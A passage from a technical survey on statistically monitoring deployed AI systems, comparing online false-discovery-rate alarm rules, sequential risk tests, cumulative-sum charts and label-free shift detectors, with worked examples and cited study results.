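In a related problem, the forecaster sees the true outcome only if the prediction set contains it. Earlier methods assumed independent data from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) removes this assumption.

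*Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions about whom to treat. It counts a treatment as a false discovery if the person does no better than similar people typically do without it. Its method, PAITS, treats people whose estimated risk of a false discovery is below a cutoff. Like OnlineSCI, PAITS becomes stricter after a false discovery and more lenient after a success. But its cutoff never falls below the target α, so it always treats people whose estimated risk is below α and can't freeze the way OnlineSCI can.

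PAITS also assigns a share of people to treatment or no treatment at random, and this share shrinks over time. Without random assignment, it might stop collecting outcomes for some kinds of people under one of the options.

Gu and colleagues prove that the FDR approaches the target in the long run, but not that it stays below the target at every point. In simulations with 50,000 people and a target of 10%, the FDR came close to the target in the simplest setting and stayed moderately above it in some harder ones. In a test on joke recommendations, the false discovery share ended near 10% in all five runs. They assume in their theory that people come from a fixed distribution, and they leave delayed outcomes and drift to future work.

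Random treatments count towards the FDR in PAITS because real people receive them. Audits need not count towards an alarm monitor's FDR, since a reviewer can audit a case without raising an alarm. The operator should count audits and alarms separately. If the 33 cases audited each day in the running example counted as alarms, about 88% of alarms would be false.

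## When another kind of monitor fits better

Case-by-case FDR control suits a stream of separate alarms that people have to review. It doesn't show whether the AI system has become worse, because the guarantee covers only the share of alarms that are false.

Suppose that in the running example the failure rate doubles to 4%, and the scores of failures also move half a standard deviation towards normal. By the earlier balance calculation, the monitor would settle at about 3.6 alarms a day instead of 4.5, with the false share still within 10%. But missed failures would rise from 16 a day to about 37.

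The operator needs a test of the whole system to notice such a decline. Below, "warning" means a signal about the system, while "alarm" still means a signal about a single case.

| Monitor | Question it answers | Promise about errors | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR control | Which cases need a review? | a limit on the expected share of false alarms | past normal cases; later outcomes are optional |
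| Sequential risk test | Has the failure rate passed a limit? | a limit on the chance of ever giving a false warning | outcomes for all cases or a random sample |
| Cumulative-sum chart | Has the failure rate risen recently? | a minimum average time between false warnings | outcomes for all cases or a random sample |
| Label-free test | Have the inputs changed in a way that probably causes failures? | a limit on false warnings, for certain kinds of change | labels for calibration only |

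### Testing whether the failure rate has passed a limit

A sequential risk test compares bounds on the failure rate before and after release. The operator uses labelled cases from before release to calculate an upper bound on the original failure rate. As outcomes arrive, the operator updates a lower bound on the average failure rate since release. The test gives a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

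In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas proved that their monitor's chance of ever giving a false warning stays below a preset level, such as 5%. The guarantee holds under any kind of drift if the cases are independent, and it allows outcomes to arrive late. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones in batches of 50 and tested for a 10% increase in errors. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the classifier's performance. The other distortions were visible to people but often harmless to the classifier, so a test for any change would have given needless warnings.

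The main weakness is that the test uses the average failure rate since release, which is slow to reflect a recent change. If the system in the running example fails on 2% of cases for a year and then on 4%, the average takes another year to pass 3%. The operator can restart the test regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false warning.

A newer version needs fewer true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let an AI judge label many cases and use a few true labels to correct its bias. In the simplest form, the estimated failure rate is:

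(judge's failure rate on unchecked cases) + (true failure rate on checked cases − judge's failure rate on checked cases)

Suppose the judge marks 5% of unchecked cases as failures. Among checked cases, it marks 5.5% as failures, but only 3% really are. Subtracting that 2.5-point excess from the 5% gives an estimated failure rate of 2.5%. The correction works on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes the estimate noisier.

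Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unchecked answers at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The method gave a warning at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average warning came at about step 450. The gain was modest, and the test mostly allowed up to a 25% chance of a false warning.

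The true labels must also come from the same period as the unchecked cases. Outcomes that arrive after 30 days show how biased the judge was a month ago, so the running example would need same-day audits. If the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, 33 audits a day would be about as informative as 50 without a judge.

### Cumulative-sum charts

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats risk monitoring as a series of bets, like the martingale checks of p-values described earlier. A simple bet for the running example has a value that starts at 1 and tends to grow if the failure rate is 4% instead of 3%. Each failure multiplies the value by 4/3, and each normal case multiplies it by 0.96/0.97. If every case has at most a 3% chance of failing, the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

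Like those martingales, the bet loses value during stable periods. After one month at the usual 2%, it would need about 85 days of outcomes at 4% to return to its starting value.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by never letting the losses build up. It adds the logarithms of the same factors and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t)

In this example, x_t is 0.288 for a failure and −0.0104 for a normal case. The chart gives a warning when C_t reaches a limit h. Because the chart keeps restarting, it will eventually give a false warning, so the guarantee is about how often this happens. With h = 12.8, the average time to a false warning is at least 365,000 cases, or a year, even if the failure rate stays at exactly 3%. If the rate jumps to 4%, the chart needs about eight days of outcomes to give a warning.

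This guarantee is weaker when failures cluster, because the calculation assumes that each case has at most a 3% chance of failing, whatever happened before it. One broken data feed can cause 45 failures in a row, which is enough to trigger a warning. The operator may want to know about the feed, but the warning wouldn't mean that the AI system has declined.

Simple charts require the operator to know the normal failure rate in advance. Feng and colleagues designed a CUSUM chart for clinical risk models that estimates normal performance from an initial period and recalculates the warning limit as the mix of patients changes. The chart tracks whether predicted risks still match outcomes. Its weakness is that it assumes performance has not yet declined during the initial period.

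Failures can become more common even when a model's scores are as informative as before. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates a change in the number of failures from a change in how informative the scores are, for models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, even if the model still ranks them correctly. Xu therefore uses one test for the number of early repayments and another for which loans they were, given that number. The first test is closely related to a CUSUM chart, but it adds up the evidence from every possible starting month, whereas a CUSUM chart uses the starting point with the strongest evidence.

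Xu ran both tests on US mortgage data from January 2016 to August 2025, with 20,000 loans a month. The test for the number gave a warning in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The test for ranking never detected that the link between scores and repayments had fallen below the allowed limit. A third test, for any change in that link, detected a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018.

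Xu also found that random variation and changes in the mix of loans could explain most of the monthly movement in a common measure of ranking accuracy. For the retrained model, they accounted for 70% of the variance, with a wide interval of 48% to 100%. A team that investigates every dip in this measure would therefore waste a lot of time. The tests assume that loans are independent once the month's overall repayment level is fixed, which may not hold for borrowers in the same town.

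### Detecting decline without new labels

Outcomes in fraud detection and credit scoring can take one to six months to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). This delay makes methods that use only inputs attractive.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extended the sequential risk test to work without labels after release. They trained a second model to predict where the first makes large errors, and used labelled data to choose a cutoff above which most predictions are right. After release, the test tracks the share of cases above the cutoff and warns if it rises too far.

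One experiment trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 data, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its warnings were false. The shifts began at case 3,300, and the average detection came at case 3,727.

The guarantee assumes that harmless cases don't cross the cutoff more often after release than before. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of the shifts they tested, though the excess was often below one percentage point. An excess of one point is small for a model with frequent errors, but in the running example it would be as large as a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%.

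*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M), which uses a different signal. D3M creates many alternative versions of a model's final layer that all fit the training data plausibly. For each of many batches of ordinary inputs, it records the largest disagreement between any version and the original model. It warns when the largest disagreement on a new batch is unusually high compared with those records.

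D3M's results varied a lot between datasets and runs. With batches of 50 cases and a 10% false positive rate, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images from new hospitals. On a heart disease dataset, it detected 69% on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. The false positive rate applies to each batch, so daily checks at 10% would give about three false warnings a month.

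D3M did well at ignoring harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on records from later six-month periods. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and D3M gave few warnings, while methods that measure only how much the inputs have shifted gave many. Nguyen and colleagues note on their project page that D3M doesn't yet work for classifiers made by prompting a language model.

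Input-drift detectors can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a detector flagged 43% of data windows from a harmless change in radio conditions, but only 13% from a change that severely damaged the model's estimates. Relying on the model's own confidence instead is also risky. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that performance estimates based on confidence are typically too optimistic when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

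No method can detect a change from inputs alone if the inputs stay the same, as when a new treatment changes which patients recover but not which patients arrive. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) therefore combines a drift detector with a small labelling budget. Experts label cases more often when inputs look unusual, but never less often than a set minimum. Across eight data streams, this gave a better balance between labelling cost and monitoring error than labelling at fixed intervals or only after a drift signal. For an operator with late outcomes, label-free detectors are probably most useful for helping decide when to pay for more audits.

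### Letting the alarm decision wait

Sometimes FDR control is the right goal, but the operator doesn't need every decision immediately. A bank has to stop a suspicious payment at once, whereas a hospital can still correct an AI-written report a few days later.

Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, gives each case a deadline. Until then, the monitor can add an alarm for that case but never withdraw one. After each new case, it looks for the largest set of alarms in which every p-value is at most:

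α × (weight of the case) × (total number of alarms in the set)

An alarm stays in the set after its case's deadline passes. The method is LOND when every deadline is immediate and works like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when no case expires. With weights fixed in advance, the FDR guarantee holds under the kind of positive dependence found in p-values from a fixed calibration set. A stricter version of the method keeps the guarantee under any dependence.

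In the running example, suppose the p-values are exact and the operator spreads the weights evenly over the first 30,000 cases. By a rough calculation, the monitor would raise this many alarms for the first month's cases:

| Time allowed for each decision | Alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One week | 85 |
| Until the end of the month | 135 |

About nine in ten alarms would be correct in each row. Waiting helps because later alarms raise the threshold for earlier cases too. But most of the benefit comes at the start, since 135 alarms a month is also the balance level of LORD++. Waiting until the outcomes arrive is pointless, because the operator would then know which cases had failed without needing a monitor.

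The release rule by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, also allows late additions, and it doesn't withdraw outputs it has already released. Rerunning the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure after every case could do so. With a target of 0.1, the procedure would release a first output with a p-value of 0.1, then withdraw it if the second had a p-value of 0.2. The guarantee for Liu and colleagues' rule doesn't cover drift.

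### Running two monitors side by side

The operator in the running example should use GAIF or LORD++ to choose cases for review, and a CUSUM chart to check whether the failure rate has passed 3%. GAIF or LORD++ limits false alarms to an expected 10% of all alarms, while the CUSUM chart limits how often the operator investigates a decline that hasn't happened. Neither guarantee depends on the other as long as the operator doesn't adjust one monitor in response to the other.

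The chart needs either every outcome or a random sample chosen without regard to alarms. It can't rely on outcomes from alarms alone, because about 90% of those cases are failures whether the system is doing well or badly.

Waiting for every outcome can be faster than auditing a sample. The table gives the approximate time from a sudden rise in failures to a warning, with each chart set to average at least a year between false warnings:

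| Labels for the chart | Rise from 2% to 4% | Rise from 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes, 30 days late | 38 days | 31 days |
| 100 random audits a day, same day | 67 days | 5 days |

A small rise in the false alarm share takes thousands of labels to confirm, and late outcomes provide 1,000 a day. The operator would need about 190 audits a day, or 47 hours of reviewing, to detect a small rise as quickly. A large rise is obvious after a few hundred labels, so audits detect it weeks before late outcomes do. An operator who has reviewers for 25 hours of audits a day should run both charts and accept up to twice as many false warnings. With fewer reviewers, the chart of late outcomes is better for detecting small rises, though a small audit can still catch a large one.

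A test like Xu's can then help explain the warning. If failures have become more common but the scores still separate them from successes as well as before, the AI system needs attention. In the example at the start of this section, the scores have also become less informative. After converting them to predicted log-odds of failure, the operator would find that the slope linking them to actual failures has fallen from 1 to 0.8. The operator should improve the monitor as well, because lowering the failure rate alone wouldn't restore its power.

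### Evidence from live systems

The published evidence for GAIF comes from Lu and colleagues' tests on simulations and stored public datasets, where the true outcomes were already available and no alarm could change them. Xu's mortgage tests and the hospital test of D3M also used past records.

The live misuse monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described earlier, show that case-by-case monitoring is practical at scale, but they are not evidence that feeding late outcomes into an FDR rule would improve it.

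An operator who wants to try GAIF should first run it silently beside the existing monitor. Reviewers would check the alarms from both without knowing which monitor raised them, and audit a random sample of the remaining cases. In the running example, GAIF would add at most about 4.5 reviews a day, or just over an hour of work. A three-month trial would give two months of complete outcomes, covering about 270 GAIF alarms. If the true share of false alarms were 10%, the estimate would typically be within four percentage points of it, provided the alarms didn't cluster.
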